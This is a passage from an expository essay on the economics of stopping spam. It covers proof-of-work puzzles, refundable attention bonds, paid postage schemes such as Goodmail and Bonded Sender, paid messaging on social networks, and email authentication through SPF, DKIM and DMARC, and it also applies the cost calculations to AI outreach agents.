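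Dwork and colleagues found that a sender can undo a step in this design without the table by doing about four forward calculations, so the puzzle favours fast processors again once they become fast enough. In their own version, the sender follows a path through a fixed table of random numbers, where each number helps to determine the next place to look. After 2,048 steps, the sender hashes the result and starts a new path unless the hash ends in enough zeros. The recipient retraces only the successful path. The slowest machine in their tests took 43 times as long as the fastest on Hashcash, but less than five times as long on this puzzle.

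They ended by doubting whether equality between processors was a good aim, because a spammer could buy many very cheap processors if these solved the puzzle as quickly as expensive ones. Back (2003), in *Microsoft publicly announces Penny Black PoW postage project*, relayed the same concern about custom hardware but did not feel qualified to judge it.

Both designs belonged to Penny Black, a Microsoft research project named after the first postage stamp. According to *The Penny Black Project*, Microsoft's overview, the researchers considered requiring senders to use processor time, perform memory accesses, complete a test that only a human could pass, or pay cash. They also designed a central server that would issue tickets to senders who did any of these. A recipient could cancel a ticket to prevent reuse, or refund it if the message was welcome. Microsoft later added a stamp similar to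 Hashcash to its Outlook email program, then dropped it in the 2010 version. SpamAssassin, a popular free filter, counted Hashcash stamps in a message's favor until its developers removed the feature in 2019.

### How hard the puzzle would have to be

Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, calculated how much computation each email would have to require to stop spam, and whether ordinary users' machines could do that much. They started with the roughly 25 billion legitimate messages that people and firms sent each day in mid-2004, from around 260 million machines. About 40% of the messages came from mailing lists, which recipients would have to exempt, leaving about 60 messages per machine per day.

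They first assume that spammers buy their machines. A $500 computer that lasts a thousand days costs 50 cents a day, and electricity and an internet connection add another 50 cents. A spammer with 100 machines who wants to earn $100 a day needs another dollar from each, so each machine must bring in $2 a day. If each message earns 0.1 cents, that takes 2,000 messages. A day has 86,400 seconds, so each puzzle must take 86,400/2,000 = 43.2 seconds to limit a machine to 2,000 messages a day.

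The puzzle time needed depends heavily on the price of 0.1 cents per message. The going rate in 2004 was nearer 0.005 cents, for which a 2.2-second puzzle would be enough. But puzzles would make spam scarcer and push the price up, and spammers had charged 0.1 cents in the past. Laurie and Clayton checked whether advertisers could pay that much. Press reports suggested that about one spam message in 33,000 led to a sale, so advertising would cost $33 per sale. Some advertisers could pay this, since a mortgage lead was worth $50 and some sellers of fake medicines charged $59.95 for pills that cost $2.50 to make.

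Later evidence makes this look too generous to spammers. Kanich and colleagues found that Storm's pharmacy campaign drew one attempted purchase per 12.4 million messages. At that rate, a price of 0.1 cents per message would come to $12,400 per sale. If Storm's operators had bought their machines at a dollar a day each, a 0.7-second puzzle would have used up all the campaign's revenue. This was only one campaign, and better filters had probably lowered the response rate by 2008. Even so, a puzzle much shorter than 43 seconds might have stopped spammers who paid for their computers.

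Storm's operators didn't pay for their machines, though, so Laurie and Clayton's other calculation assumed that spammers had hijacked a million machines and could use them to solve puzzles. This was a cautious figure, because the MyDoom virus had infected one in 85 customers of a large British internet provider, which would mean three million machines worldwide. A machine that solved puzzles in the background would also be harder to detect than one that poured out email. To keep spam to 1% of the volume of legitimate mail, the million machines could send only 250 million messages a day, or 250 each, so each puzzle would have to take 346 seconds.

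| | Bought machines | Hijacked machines |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit per machine | 2,000 messages | 250 messages |
| Length of the puzzle | 43.2 seconds | 346 seconds |
| Computing time for 60 legitimate messages | 43 minutes | 5 hours 46 minutes |
| Daily limit divided by 60 | 33, or 8 on a slow machine | 4 |
| Customers who would exceed it in a day | 0.62% | 1.56% |
| Customers who would exceed it in an hour | 5% | 13% |

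Spammers who buy machines can choose fast ones, so Laurie and Clayton allowed for legitimate senders' machines being four times slower. That was the speed gap that remained with the best memory-bound puzzle. This allowance cuts the margin from 33 to 8. They made no such allowance for hijacked machines, which are a mix of fast and slow.

The last two rows of the table come from one day's records for about 50,000 customers of the British provider. Laurie and Clayton removed one customer whose machine a spammer was using, four with viruses and 145 whose mail was looping. Of the rest, 93.5% sent fewer than 60 messages, but a few sent hundreds. A limit of 250 messages a day is only about 11 an hour. The hourly figures are worse because a hijacked machine can work all night, while many people switch on a computer shortly before they write.

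The hourly figures somewhat overstate the burden, since a sender in no hurry could queue messages until the computer caught up. Some of the heaviest senders were also running mailing lists and might not have needed stamps. But even with all mailing lists excluded, an average user's computer would have had to work for nearly six hours a day.

The 1% target is easier to dispute. A 43.2-second puzzle would have limited a million hijacked machines to two billion spam messages a day, down from 47 billion, and filters could then have dealt with those. The calculation therefore shows that proof of work could not have replaced filters, but it leaves open whether puzzles could have helped alongside them. Even then, a 43-second puzzle on every message would have been a lot to ask of legitimate senders.

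### Charging only for introductions

Back read the paper before publication and sent Clayton a reply, *Re: 3. Proof-of-work analysis* (Back, 2004), which he also forwarded to a cryptography mailing list. He mainly argued that senders could be required to solve a puzzle only when they wrote to somebody new. He presumed, without giving figures, that most email passes between people who already correspond. A user could then handle a much harder puzzle. If six of the 60 daily messages go to strangers, at 346 seconds each they take 35 minutes of computing, compared with nearly six hours for all 60, and the margin rises from 4 to about 40.

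Laurie (2004), in *3. Proof-of-work analysis*, replied that his paper with Clayton had set out to test proof of work on its own. He agreed that charging only strangers might well change the calculations, but said it would bring many complications. His description of the paper is fair, but Dwork and colleagues had already included the strangers-only rule when they restated the scheme in 2003. Laurie and Clayton had therefore refuted a simpler proposal than the one Dwork and colleagues were defending.

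Back himself named some complications. If a recipient's program automatically approved every sender who had solved one puzzle, a spammer could solve one and then send more mail without solving another. He therefore wanted the recipient to do something, such as reply, before the program approved a sender. He worried more about online shops, because they send large amounts of mail to new customers and would save little. He also expected spam to continue in a more targeted form, since advertisers still send paper mail, which costs far more.

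Requiring computation only for first contacts helps people who rarely write to strangers, but not recruiters, journalists or small firms looking for customers, whose messages are mostly first contacts. It also lets hijacked machines write, without doing the computation, to everyone who has already approved their owners.

### Whether the puzzle or the reputation does the work

*Proof of Work can Work* (Liu and Camp, 2006) proposed basing the difficulty of a sender's puzzle on the sender's record. *The Economics of Proof-of-Work* (Liu, 2007) gives the details. Every unknown sender starts with a hard puzzle. The puzzle becomes easy after several legitimate messages, but it becomes hard again for a set period if the system detects spam from that sender. New senders get a hard puzzle because CipherTrust, a security company, found that about 30% of email came from network addresses it had not seen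 before, and that more than 95% of this mail was malicious.

Liu simulated the scheme with a filter that detected 99% of spam and wrongly flagged 1% of legitimate messages. Spammers needed an average of 349 seconds of computing per message, close to the 346 that Laurie and Clayton had required. Legitimate users needed about 52 seconds, which is still high because sending 75 messages a day (the average Liu took from Laurie and Clayton's earlier version) would take over an hour of computing.

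A little algebra separates the two parts of the scheme. Let H be the hard puzzle, L the easy one and p the share of a sender's messages that meet the hard one. The sender's average cost is

L + p(H − L)

If L is zero, the expected work is pH, so the ratio of a spammer's work to an honest sender's is the ratio of their values of p. Making the puzzle harder increases the work for both and leaves the ratio unchanged. The reputation system determines p, so it alone separates spammers from everyone else, and the puzzle only sets how much work each of them does. The separation also depends on false positives. If each false positive leads to hard puzzles for ten messages, a filter that wrongly flags 1% of legitimate mail makes an honest sender solve the hard puzzle about 10% of the time.

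A recipient with a filter this accurate could also just discard the messages it flagged. Of the 47 billion daily spam messages in 2004, 470 million would remain, about 2% of the number of legitimate messages, and nobody would need puzzles. However, the filter would also discard 1% of legitimate mail.

*Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange* (Gardner-Stephen, 2007) makes the best case for adding a puzzle. Its scheme ignores the sender's history and requires about an hour of computation for any message that a filter suspects. Because honest senders whom the filter misjudges can still get through, the filter can treat a message as suspect even if it is only 5% likely to be spam. Gardner-Stephen calculates that with a filter that is right 99.9% of the time, legitimate senders would spend an average of 3.6 seconds per message, and spammers would spend almost 1,000 times as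 long.

That factor of 1,000 is another way of stating the filter's accuracy. A spammer can also refuse to do the work, abandoning every message the filter challenges and still delivering the one in a thousand it doesn't. Gardner-Stephen would temporarily block machines that keep refusing, but that requires keeping a record of senders after all, if only briefly.

John Levine, an email consultant, pointed out a weakness in the reputation system in CircleID's *Another Try at Proof-of-Work e-Postage Email* (2006). Spammers had many more hijacked machines than they used at any one time, so they could look up which ones had good records and send from those, as they already did to get round blocklists. The owners of those machines would then find their own email slow or impossible to send. A commenter, Matthew Elvey, replied that most home computers would never earn a good enough record to be worth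 stealing, and that their owners would only face a six-minute puzzle when writing to someone new. Levine answered that there was little reason to bother with puzzles if providers still needed all the other limits and filters. He also reported that Dwork had agreed, in conversation, that hijacked machines made proof of work unusable.

The puzzle's only separate use in such a system could be to add a small cost to each new identity. If a newcomer has to solve ten hard puzzles before the required work falls, each new name takes about an hour of computing. At Laurie and Clayton's figure of a dollar a day for a machine, that hour costs four cents, much less than the domain name usually does, and it costs a spammer with hijacked machines nothing.

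No large test ever settled the matter. In Liu's simulation, everyone has already adopted the scheme, but according to a 2018 post to the same mailing list, *Proof of Work is the worst way to do a BlockChain*, nobody had ever implemented it. Back had foreseen the adoption problem. To reduce false positives, he counted Hashcash in a sender's favour but did not require it, so people could benefit before their correspondents had the software.

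### The same sums for AI senders

Two of Laurie and Clayton's premises, unequal computing power and high margins, apply to outreach agents with little change. Computing power is still unequal, probably more so than in 2004, since a firm can rent a data centre's worth of machines while an individual may write from a phone. Engineers have also built chips for bitcoin, a digital currency that uses a similar proof of work, and the same technology could solve Hashcash puzzles about a thousand times faster than an ordinary processor. Laurie and Clayton worried about advertisers who could pay $33 per sale, and many firms that sell software or services to other businesses can pay much more.

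Stolen machines were the deciding factor in 2004, but their importance should be estimated again. Most firms that use outreach agents are legitimate and pay for their computing, so the calculation for bought machines is now more relevant. However, the price per message in that calculation is out of date. An outreach agent spends between 0.5 and 5 cents on a message before solving any puzzle, which is five to fifty times the 0.1 cents that Laurie and Clayton feared.

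At a dollar per machine per day, their 346-second puzzle costs 0.4 cents. In the congestion model, with twenty readings a day worth $0.50 each, adding that to the cost of a half-cent message cuts the number that arrive from 2,000 to about 1,100, while adding it to a five-cent message cuts the number from 200 to 185. To bring the half-cent sender's cost back up to five cents per message, the puzzle would have to take about 65 minutes on such a machine, or much longer on a slow one. Abadi and colleagues noted that it would also have to get longer each time computing became cheaper.

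The average of 60 legitimate messages per machine means much less now that many agents share the same hardware in a data centre. The gap between good and bad senders has also changed. A spammer in 2004 wanted to send tens of thousands of messages a day from each machine, so a limit of 2,000 would have hurt its business. An outreach agent that researches each recipient may make money on 200 a day, no more than some of the British provider's legitimate customers were already sending.

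## Charging senders in money, 2002 to 2012

Unlike computing time spent on a puzzle, a payment benefits whoever receives it. Between 2002 and 2012, economists and companies proposed many ways to charge senders, which differed in who received the money and when.

Under postage, the sender pays an email provider a nonrefundable fee for each message. Other proposals let recipients set a price and keep the money. In 2002 the computer scientist Scott Fahlman suggested that people sell "interrupt rights" to strangers, and Prospect's *The spam solution* (2003) argued that users should have property rights in their inboxes and charge senders for access.

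A refundable deposit costs an honest sender less. *An Economic Answer to Unsolicited Communication* (Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash, 2004) proposed the best-known version, the attention bond, which applies only to strangers. The recipient names a sum, and an unknown sender deposits it with a third party. The recipient's program delivers the message once it has confirmation of the deposit. After opening the message, the recipient may take the money for any reason. Otherwise, the sender gets it back after a set time. Recipients can also exempt a sender from future deposits.

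### Postage in the laboratory

In *Markets for Attention*, Sunder, Cronin and colleagues (2002) ran two laboratory experiments on email postage. They hoped that a price would discipline senders and help recipients judge a message before reading it. Senders who had to pay became more selective and sent fewer messages. *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication* (Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash, 2006) reports that a charge per message reduced communication more than a flat fee for access did. That makes sense, because a flat fee doesn't add to the cost of the next message.

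Recipients did not treat postage as a sign of importance. They may have been right, because postage shows that a message is worth something to its sender, and an advertiser may highly value a message that nobody else wants.

A trial inside a large company had a different result. Workers could attach amounts of a virtual currency to their emails, and the amount made a statistically significant difference to how quickly recipients opened them, according to an abstract quoted in *synthetic economy to tackle email overload* (Ascher, 2008). But colleagues share an employer, so what matters to one often matters to another, and these colleagues also traded the currency among themselves. Neither of these reasons to respond to the amount applies between strangers. Robert Kraut and James Morris, two of the experimenters, later helped to propose a voluntary scheme that would give strangers a reason.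 As an article from the Cato Institute describes it, senders would attach whatever postage they liked and the recipient would receive it.

### Which messages get through

Loder and colleagues built a model to compare these charges with filters. If the recipient reads a message, it is worth s to the sender and r to the recipient, and r can be negative. Sending costs c_s and reading costs c_r. The sender and recipient together gain if s + r is greater than c_s + c_r. The sender knows s, but neither knows r until the recipient has read the message.

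With open access, people send every message for which s exceeds c_s, and every message sent arrives. A tax of t per message raises the sender's threshold to c_s + t. A deposit of φ, lost with probability p, raises it to c_s + pφ. The model also includes a perfect filter, which costs nothing, makes no mistakes and delivers a message only if r is at least c_r.

The following example uses invented values. Sending a message costs 1 cent and reading it costs 10. The tax and the deposit are each 20 cents, and the recipient keeps the deposit only if the message was not worth reading.

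| Message | s | r | Joint gain | Open access | Perfect filter | Tax | Deposit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An old friend gets in touch | 50 | 100 | 139 | Arrives | Arrives | Arrives | Arrives, refunded |
| A stranger reports an error on the recipient's website | 5 | 200 | 194 | Arrives | Arrives | Not sent | Arrives, refunded |
| A pollster asks for an opinion | 60 | 0 | 49 | Arrives | Blocked | Arrives | Arrives, kept |
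| An untargeted advertisement | 2 | 0 | −9 | Arrives | Blocked | Not sent | Not sent |
| A fraud | 60 | −500 | −451 | Arrives | Blocked | Arrives | Arrives, kept |

A deposit works better than a perfect filter only for the pollster's message. Reading it costs the recipient 10 cents and brings no benefit, so the filter blocks it. With a deposit, the recipient keeps 20 cents and gains 10 cents overall, while the pollster still gains 39 cents. The tax also lets the poll through, but the recipient doesn't get the money and loses 10 cents.

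The tax does worst with the report of an error, which is worth a lot to the recipient but benefits the stranger too little to be worth paying 20 cents to send. The fraud gets past both charges because the sender can afford them, and 20 cents covers little of a $5 loss. In practice a recipient could use a filter and a deposit together, and Loder and colleagues expect some combinations to do better than either alone.

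Even a perfect filter can keep people from getting messages they want. If sending a message costs one cent, the filter passes one in ten of a sender's messages, and the sender cannot tell which recipients will want them, each delivered message costs 10 cents. A sender who gains only 5 cents from being read will then stop sending, even to people who would have wanted the messages.

To see how often a deposit wins, Loder and colleagues let s and r vary independently, with every value in a range equally likely. Suppose s runs from 0 to 100 cents and r from −20 to 20, sending is free and reading costs 10 cents. For now, the recipient keeps every deposit. The average gains per possible message, in cents, are then:

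| Rule | Recipient's gain | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|
| Open access | −10 | 40 |
| Perfect filter | 1.25 | 13.75 |
| Deposit of 10 cents | 0 | 40.5 |
| Deposit of 55 cents | 20.25 | 30.4 |

The filter does badly here because it ignores what senders gain, which is large in this example. The example also includes no seriously harmful messages. If the worst message cost the recipient $5 instead of 20 cents, the average message would do so much damage that the best deposit would be high enough to stop all mail. The filter would then do better because it would still deliver the few messages worth having. The case for deposits is therefore strongest for messages that waste a little time and weakest for fraud.

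### When recipients would keep the money

The two deposits in the table come from the model's formulas. The sum that maximises the joint gain is the cost of reading minus the average value of a message to the recipient:

c_r − average r = 10 − 0 = 10 cents

A selfish recipient would ask for more:

½ × [(highest s − c_s) − (average r − c_r)] = ½ × [100 − (−10)] = 55 cents

Recipients have a monopoly on their own attention and charge a monopoly price for it. Raising the deposit from 10 to 55 cents cuts the share of possible messages that people send from 90% to 45% and makes the joint gain lower than under open access.

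A recipient can also keep a deposit after enjoying the message. In the first example, the old friend still gains 29 cents after losing 20, so the recipient can take the money, exempt the friend from future deposits and expect to hear from them again. The friend can't credibly threaten to stop writing when the friendship is worth more than the deposit. But the stranger who found an error gains only 5 cents, so if recipients usually keep the money, the deposit acts as a tax and the stranger will not write.

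Loder and colleagues give some reasons for recipients to be fair. Returning a deposit shows the sender that the recipient's interest is real. Public refunds attract other senders who could not afford to lose a deposit. Senders who can write to only a few people will choose recipients who ask for smaller deposits. People who write to each other take turns as sender, so each may prefer to drop the deposits altogether. These reasons matter little to a famous investor whom thousands of strangers want to reach, because the investor has no close substitute, will never write to most of those strangers and doesn't need a reputation for generosity.

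The temptation also weakens the screening that a deposit is supposed to provide. If recipients keep money only from unwelcome senders, good messages cost less to send than bad ones. But in the model, selfish recipients also take more from senders who can pay more. Good messages are then sure to cost less than bad ones only if, on average, their extra value to the recipient exceeds any extra amount their senders could gain.

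Some recipients might fake an interest to attract deposits. Sending the money to a charity would remove that motive, but the recipient would then lose 10 cents on every poll, and the pollster's message would no longer be a case where the deposit works better than the filter.

### How a charge can help the people who pay it

Anderson and de Palma (2003), in *Information Congestion*, start from congestion, which Loder and colleagues leave out. Their model resembles the simple congestion model, but senders differ in how much they gain from being read, and the recipient decides how many messages to read. The last sender to enter just breaks even:

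(φ/n) × π(n) = γ

Here φ is the number of messages the recipient reads (earlier it was a deposit), n is the number that arrive, π(n) is what the last sender gains if its message is read, and γ is the cost of sending a message.

Identical senders break even whatever the charge, as in the simple model, but senders who differ may not all do so. Suppose a recipient reads 20 messages a day. Twenty firms would each gain $5 from being read, and any number of others would each gain 50 cents. Each sender can send one message, for half a cent. Then 2,000 messages arrive, each has a 1% chance of being read, and each of the twenty firms earns 4.5 cents on average.

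A charge of 4.5 cents per message cuts the number of messages to 200 and raises the chance of being read to 10%. Each of the twenty firms earns 45 cents after paying the charge, ten times as much as before, and the other firms still break even. Nobody loses, and whoever collects the charge receives $9 a day. If the full cost of sending rises just above 50 cents, the other firms stop sending, the recipient reads all twenty remaining messages, and each sender keeps almost $4.50.

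These numbers favor the argument because a few senders gain far more than the rest. If gains fell in a straight line from the best sender to the worst, and the recipient always read the same number of messages, a charge would leave senders as a group worse off unless they got the revenue back. Anderson and de Palma's general result is that a small charge raises the sum of senders' profits and the revenue when more messages arrive than the recipient reads and the more profitable messages are at least as useful to the recipient as the others. They also describe earlier work by Timothy Van Zandt in which firms value recipients differently. A charge makes each firm stop messaging the people least likely to buy from it, so each firm faces less competition for its most likely buyers, and every firm can end up better off.

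The recipient may respond by reading more, because the average message has improved. But this depends on profitable messages being useful ones. If the most profitable messages are the least useful, they crowd out the others, and a higher charge removes useful messages first, which gives the recipient reason to read even less. Anderson and de Palma compare this case to Gresham's law, the saying that bad money drives out good. In the earlier table, a 20-cent tax stops the report of an error and lets the fraud through. Any charge that ignores what the recipient thinks of the message carries this risk. Joseph and Thevaranjan (2008), in *Investigating pricing solutions to combat spam*, similarly object that postage makes no use of email's "interactivity".

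It also matters who sets the price. A recipient charges too much because it ignores the senders' losses. A monopoly provider ignores the recipient's annoyance, but it has a good reason to prevent crowding, since a sender will pay twice as much for a message that is sure to be read as for one with a 50% chance. Anderson and de Palma find that the provider's price is better for society when messages are moderately annoying, and the recipient's is better when they are either hardly annoying or very annoying.

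### Levine's objections

John Levine, the consultant who thought reputation made puzzles redundant, has argued against email charges for more than twenty years. In his blog post *Attention Bonds* (2008), he objected that economists assumed criminals would follow the rules. If email carried money, fraudsters could forge payments from fake banks, or trick people into emailing them and keep the charges. A dishonest bank could confirm every deposit but never hand over the money, so each bank would need to know which of the others to trust.

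Another problem was the cost of handling the payments. In *How much money is there in e-postage?* (2005), Levine assumed 100 billion emails a day. He subtracted 80 billion as spam that would not pay, then half of the rest as mail from known senders. That left 10 billion emails with a one-cent stamp, or $100 million a day. He expected email providers to demand most of that and allowed 10%, or $10 million, for the bank that ran the system. Since much of the spam would carry forged stamps, the bank might have to check 90 billion messages a day, with about a hundredth of a cent to spend on each. It would also have to sell the stamps, pay recipients and fight lawsuits. Levine thought this was well beyond the technology of the time.

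In *My take on e-postage* (2004), a discussion on an anti-spam mailing list, one participant pointed out that a customer could buy a thousand stamps at once, so nobody would have to process one-cent purchases. Another answered that somebody must still check whether each stamp has been used before. Selling stamps in bulk does not reduce the cost of that check. Deposits add another difficulty. The better they work, the more of them go back to senders, so the bank cannot rely on a share of what recipients keep for its income.

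Levine also worried about poor senders. A two-dollar bond would take a large part of a week's spending money from someone writing from an internet café in Ghana or Nepal, who probably had no bank account to pay it from. Recipients could ask for less, but even a one-cent refundable deposit requires an account. It would be better to make payment optional, so that a deposit helps a message past the filter and mail without one is filtered as before. Raymond argued similarly in *Pay For E-mail Crowd Missing the Point* that senders can be "at risk" while email stays free. He had an interest in the matter, since he held a patent on attention bonds through his company, Vanquish.

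Levine's last objection was that a payment system needs authentication, a check that a message comes from the sender it names. Otherwise a spammer can pose as a friend who is exempt from deposits. But he argued that once authentication is in place, keeping a record of each sender's conduct is a more direct way to deal with spam than charging money.

Loder and colleagues accepted in 2004 that any realistic scheme would need strong identities, but denied that these would be enough, because a spammer who can easily get a new identity can start again with a clean record. A deposit puts the sender's money at risk from the first message, before any record exists. They are right that identities alone leave this gap. Levine is more convincing on fraud and cost, at least for a system like email, where many thousands of independent networks would have to pay each other.

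His opinion has not changed. In *e-postage still doesn't work* (2014), he agreed that Bitcoin's "claim to fame" was preventing people from spending the same money twice, but he still rejected e-postage. In July 2026, in *History of the Economics of the Internet?*, he listed e-postage among "superficially appealing bad ideas" and wrote that his 2003 paper on it needed little more than a few extra zeros.

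### Goodmail

Goodmail Systems, founded in 2003, came closest to selling postage on a large scale. Companies paid what Goodmail called a fraction of a penny per message, according to Netimperative, and recipients paid nothing. Participating email providers marked the messages with a blue-ribbon icon to show that Goodmail vouched for the sender, and they received a share of the fees.

AOL and Yahoo were the first large providers to join Goodmail's scheme. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, feared that charities and others with long mailing lists would have to pay or lose their readers, and that recipients would never know which messages they had missed. According to EFF, both companies promised to keep their free lists of senders approved for good mailing practice. Comcast, Cox, Verizon and Roadrunner joined later, and Goodmail's customers included the White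 House and the retailer Target.

Yahoo ended its deal with Goodmail in February 2010. Its product manager explained in MediaPost's *Yahoo Ended Goodmail Systems Deal Early This Year* that Yahoo could offer the same functions itself. This was a serious loss for Goodmail, whose income depended on how many people its messages could reach. The company tried to sell itself, but the buyer withdrew at the last minute, and Goodmail closed in February 2011. Its co-founder, Daniel Dreymann, said he could not sustain the losses.

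The failed sale explains when Goodmail shut down better than it explains why the company was losing money. Atkins (2011) argued in *Goodmail Shutting Down* that companies with good mailing practices already reached the inbox and had little reason to pay. Some firms that send email for others offered Goodmail to their customers for free and still had trouble finding takers. EmailKarma's *goodmail announcement* adds that many marketers found the technology too complex to install and that support from providers was growing too slowly.

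The promise to EFF probably made matters worse for Goodmail. It protected charities, but it also let any sender with good mailing habits reach AOL and Yahoo users for free. Without the promise, Goodmail might have had more customers, but only because providers would have been holding back mail that their users wanted.

### Bonded Sender

Bonded Sender, run by the email equipment company IronPort, put a sender's money at risk instead of charging for each message. According to *SPAM* (2011), a survey of anti-spam methods, a sender paid to apply, bought an annual licence and posted a bond. In return, participating providers let the sender's mail past their filters. Each spam complaint cost the sender part of the bond, which went to an independent non-profit organisation, so recipients had nothing to gain from a false complaint.

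IronPort's chief executive, Scott Weiss, told Tech Monitor that at first senders would not pay until providers used the list, and providers saw no point in a list with hardly anybody on it. Microsoft helped to solve this problem by using Bonded Sender at Hotmail and MSN, which it announced in May 2004 after five months of use. Neither company paid the other. Microsoft hoped to save on handling complaints about lost mail, and Weiss said the programme was only meant to break even.

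Bonded Sender did little for senders the recipient didn't know, although its bond resembled an attention bond. Its rules required recipients to have consented in some form, even if only by leaving a pre-ticked box ticked. Its purpose was to keep newsletters and receipts out of the junk folder.

The bond did not last. InternetNews' *NAI Links With IronPort's Bonded Sender Program* (2003) gives a minimum of $50,000 for high-volume senders. By the time the email company Return Path bought the programme, the largest bonds were about $4,000, according to a Return Path vice president quoted in MediaPost's *Return Path Acquires Whitelist Company*. Either IronPort had cut the requirement sharply or the two reports describe different things. In April 2006 Return Path abolished the bond, tightened its standards and renamed the programme Sender Score Certified, according to Gupta (2006), in *Return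 Path Drops Bond Requirement*. One of the company's investors said in AVC's *Sender Score Certified* that Return Path had rebuilt the service around a database of senders' reputations.

For a firm that mailed millions of customers, losing its place on the list was probably a much bigger threat than losing $4,000. Once Return Path could monitor senders directly and remove offenders, the bond added little deterrence and gave senders a reason not to sign up.

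Return Path's certification service, which no longer required a bond, outlived Goodmail. *Goodmail alternatives* (2011) notes that Yahoo, Hotmail and Comcast accepted the certification when Goodmail closed. It did not guarantee a place in the inbox, but Hotmail, for example, lifted its hourly limits for certified senders. Companies still pay for certification. Validity, which sells it, reports that the price comparison site Confused.com cancelled in mid-2024 and that the share of its mail reaching inboxes fell by more than 20% within weeks. This is a seller's account of one customer, but it suggests that some legitimate senders still have trouble with filters.

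Other plans to charge email senders never got as far. A draft technical standard for postage, *An SMTP Extension for email postage* (2008), expired without adoption. In 2009 the press reported that Yahoo wanted users to put one-cent charity stamps on their emails, but Yahoo had no plans to build the system, according to Word to the Wise's *E-Postage Just Won't Die* (2009).

### Paid messages on social networks

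Social networks could charge for messages much more easily than email providers could. A single company knows both users, holds the sender's payment details and delivers the message, so it doesn't need to settle accounts with thousands of other networks.

LinkedIn, the professional network, sells subscriptions that include a monthly allowance of InMail, messages to people outside the subscriber's contacts. It originally returned the credit for a message if the recipient did not respond within a week, so a recruiter whose messages were ignored could keep using the same credits on new people. In 2015 LinkedIn reversed the rule. It now returns the credit if the recipient responds within 90 days, even to say no, and senders lose the credits for messages that people ignore. This is close to a refundable deposit, except that LinkedIn keeps the money instead of the recipient, who therefore gains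 nothing from treating the sender unfairly.

InMail has lasted partly because recruiters and salespeople can earn thousands of dollars from one good reply. They are also paying to reach people whose email addresses they may not have, as well as to get past a filter.

In December 2012 Facebook tried a simpler scheme, letting some users pay about a dollar to put a message in a stranger's main inbox instead of a folder that few people opened. It also tested higher prices for messages to well-known people, including $100 for its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. In 2015 it replaced the folder with a list of message requests, which anyone could send to without paying. Facebook earned its money from advertising and had less to gain than LinkedIn from charging for private messages.

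Email users who want such a system have to organise it themselves. A proposal on the forum LessWrong, *could we solve this email mess if we all moved to paid*, suggested that members accept paid emails alongside their ordinary inboxes, with the sender paying only if the recipient replied. This is the reverse of LinkedIn's present rule. Charging only for replies rewards recipients for answering, but it lets senders write free to any number of people who will ignore them. The author asked who would join if at least 50 others did. IronPort, with its empty list, had faced the same difficulty in attracting its first participants.

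## Authentication and sender reputation, 2003 to 2026

John Levine objected that charges only work if the recipient can tell who is writing. Reputation has the same requirement, and email did not meet it. The sender's program fills in the "From" line that the recipient sees, and for decades nothing stopped it from using somebody else's address. Engineers began to fix this in 2003 with the first drafts of the Sender Policy Framework (SPF). DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) became a published standard in 2007. In 2012 a group of email providers and financial firms introduced Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance (DMARC), which builds on the other two.

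### A receipt and a fake invoice

Every email carries two sender addresses, as Länge, Ballreich and colleagues explain in *From Matrix to Metrics* (2026). Mail servers use the envelope address when they transfer a message, and the recipient's email program displays the other address in the From line. The two can differ for legitimate reasons, such as forwarding, or because someone is committing fraud.

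Suppose a bookshop that owns oakbooks.example emails Alice a receipt. A fraudster also sends her a fake invoice with an oakbooks.example address in the From line. The fraudster owns quickpost.example, has set it up correctly, and uses it in the envelope.

Under SPF, a domain's owner publishes a list of the network addresses that may send its mail, and Alice's provider checks whether the connecting server is on the list for the envelope domain. The receipt passes because the shop's server is on the shop's list. The fake invoice also passes, because the fraudster's server is on the list for quickpost.example and SPF ignores the From line.

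DKIM checks the message itself. The shop keeps a private key and publishes the matching public key. Its server hashes the body and some of the headers, including the From line, and signs the result with the private key. Alice's provider fetches the public key and checks the signature against the message that arrived. The check fails if anyone has altered the signed text on the way. The receipt passes, but so does the invoice, because the fraudster can sign it with the key for quickpost.example. The fraudster could also leave the signature out, and the provider could infer little from that, since many honest senders don't sign their mail.

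DMARC requires a domain that has passed SPF or DKIM to match the domain in the From line, a check that neither SPF nor DKIM makes. Engineers call this match alignment.

| Check | Receipt | Fake invoice |
|---|---|---|
| SPF | Passes for oakbooks.example | Passes for quickpost.example |
| DKIM | Passes for oakbooks.example | Passes for quickpost.example |
| DMARC | Passes, because the domains match | Fails, because the From line shows oakbooks.example |

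The shop's published policy now mainly determines what happens to the invoice. With "reject", the shop asks providers to refuse mail that fails the check, and with "quarantine", it asks them to treat that mail as spam. With "none", it asks for no action, so the invoice goes on to the provider's ordinary filter and may well reach Alice.

These checks produce false positives too. If Alice forwards her mail from an old account, SPF fails because the forwarding server is not on the shop's list. The DKIM signature survives forwarding, but a mailing list that adds a footer to each message usually breaks it. Yahoo acknowledges in its *FAQs* that its own reject policy can interfere with some long-standing, authorised uses of its addresses. Länge and colleagues therefore recommend that owners start with "none", collect the reports that providers send about failures, fix their settings and only then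 move to "reject".

### What a valid signature leaves open

A fraudster can get around DMARC by registering a lookalike domain instead of forging a real one. Anyone can register oakbooks-billing.example, publish the right records and put that domain in the From line, and the message will pass SPF, DKIM and DMARC. Marketers who openly send from their own domains pass the same checks.

Published figures suggest that most unwanted mail passes authentication. The security company Darktrace analysed 17.8 million phishing emails and found that 62% passed DMARC, according to Security Magazine's *62% of phishing emails can bypass DMARC verification checks* (2024). Cloudflare, which also sells email security, puts the share of unwanted messages that passed authentication at 89%, and notes that attackers often send from Google's and Microsoft's own services. Both companies counted messages they had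 classified as bad, and such samples may leave out forgeries that a mail server had already refused, so the figures are a poor measure of how much forgery DMARC stops. They show, however, that a pass is very weak evidence that a message is welcome.

Authentication also gives a filter a stable name to attach conduct to. When anyone could send mail as oakbooks.example, some of the complaints about that name were about mail forged by strangers. Once the shop signs its mail, a provider can count the complaints about signed messages and hold the shop responsible for them. Yahoo sends its complaint reports to the owner of the signing domain and has stopped offering them by network address. It also judges senders by domain and counts forged mail towards a domain's volume, which gives owners a reason to publish a strict policy.

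Domain names only partly replaced network addresses as the basis for judging senders. Google's *Email sender guidelines* describe quotas for both, and when a shared address reaches its quota, every domain that sends from it has to stop. A small firm that rents space on a shared server can therefore be unable to send mail because other customers have used up the quota.

### Why newcomers pay dues

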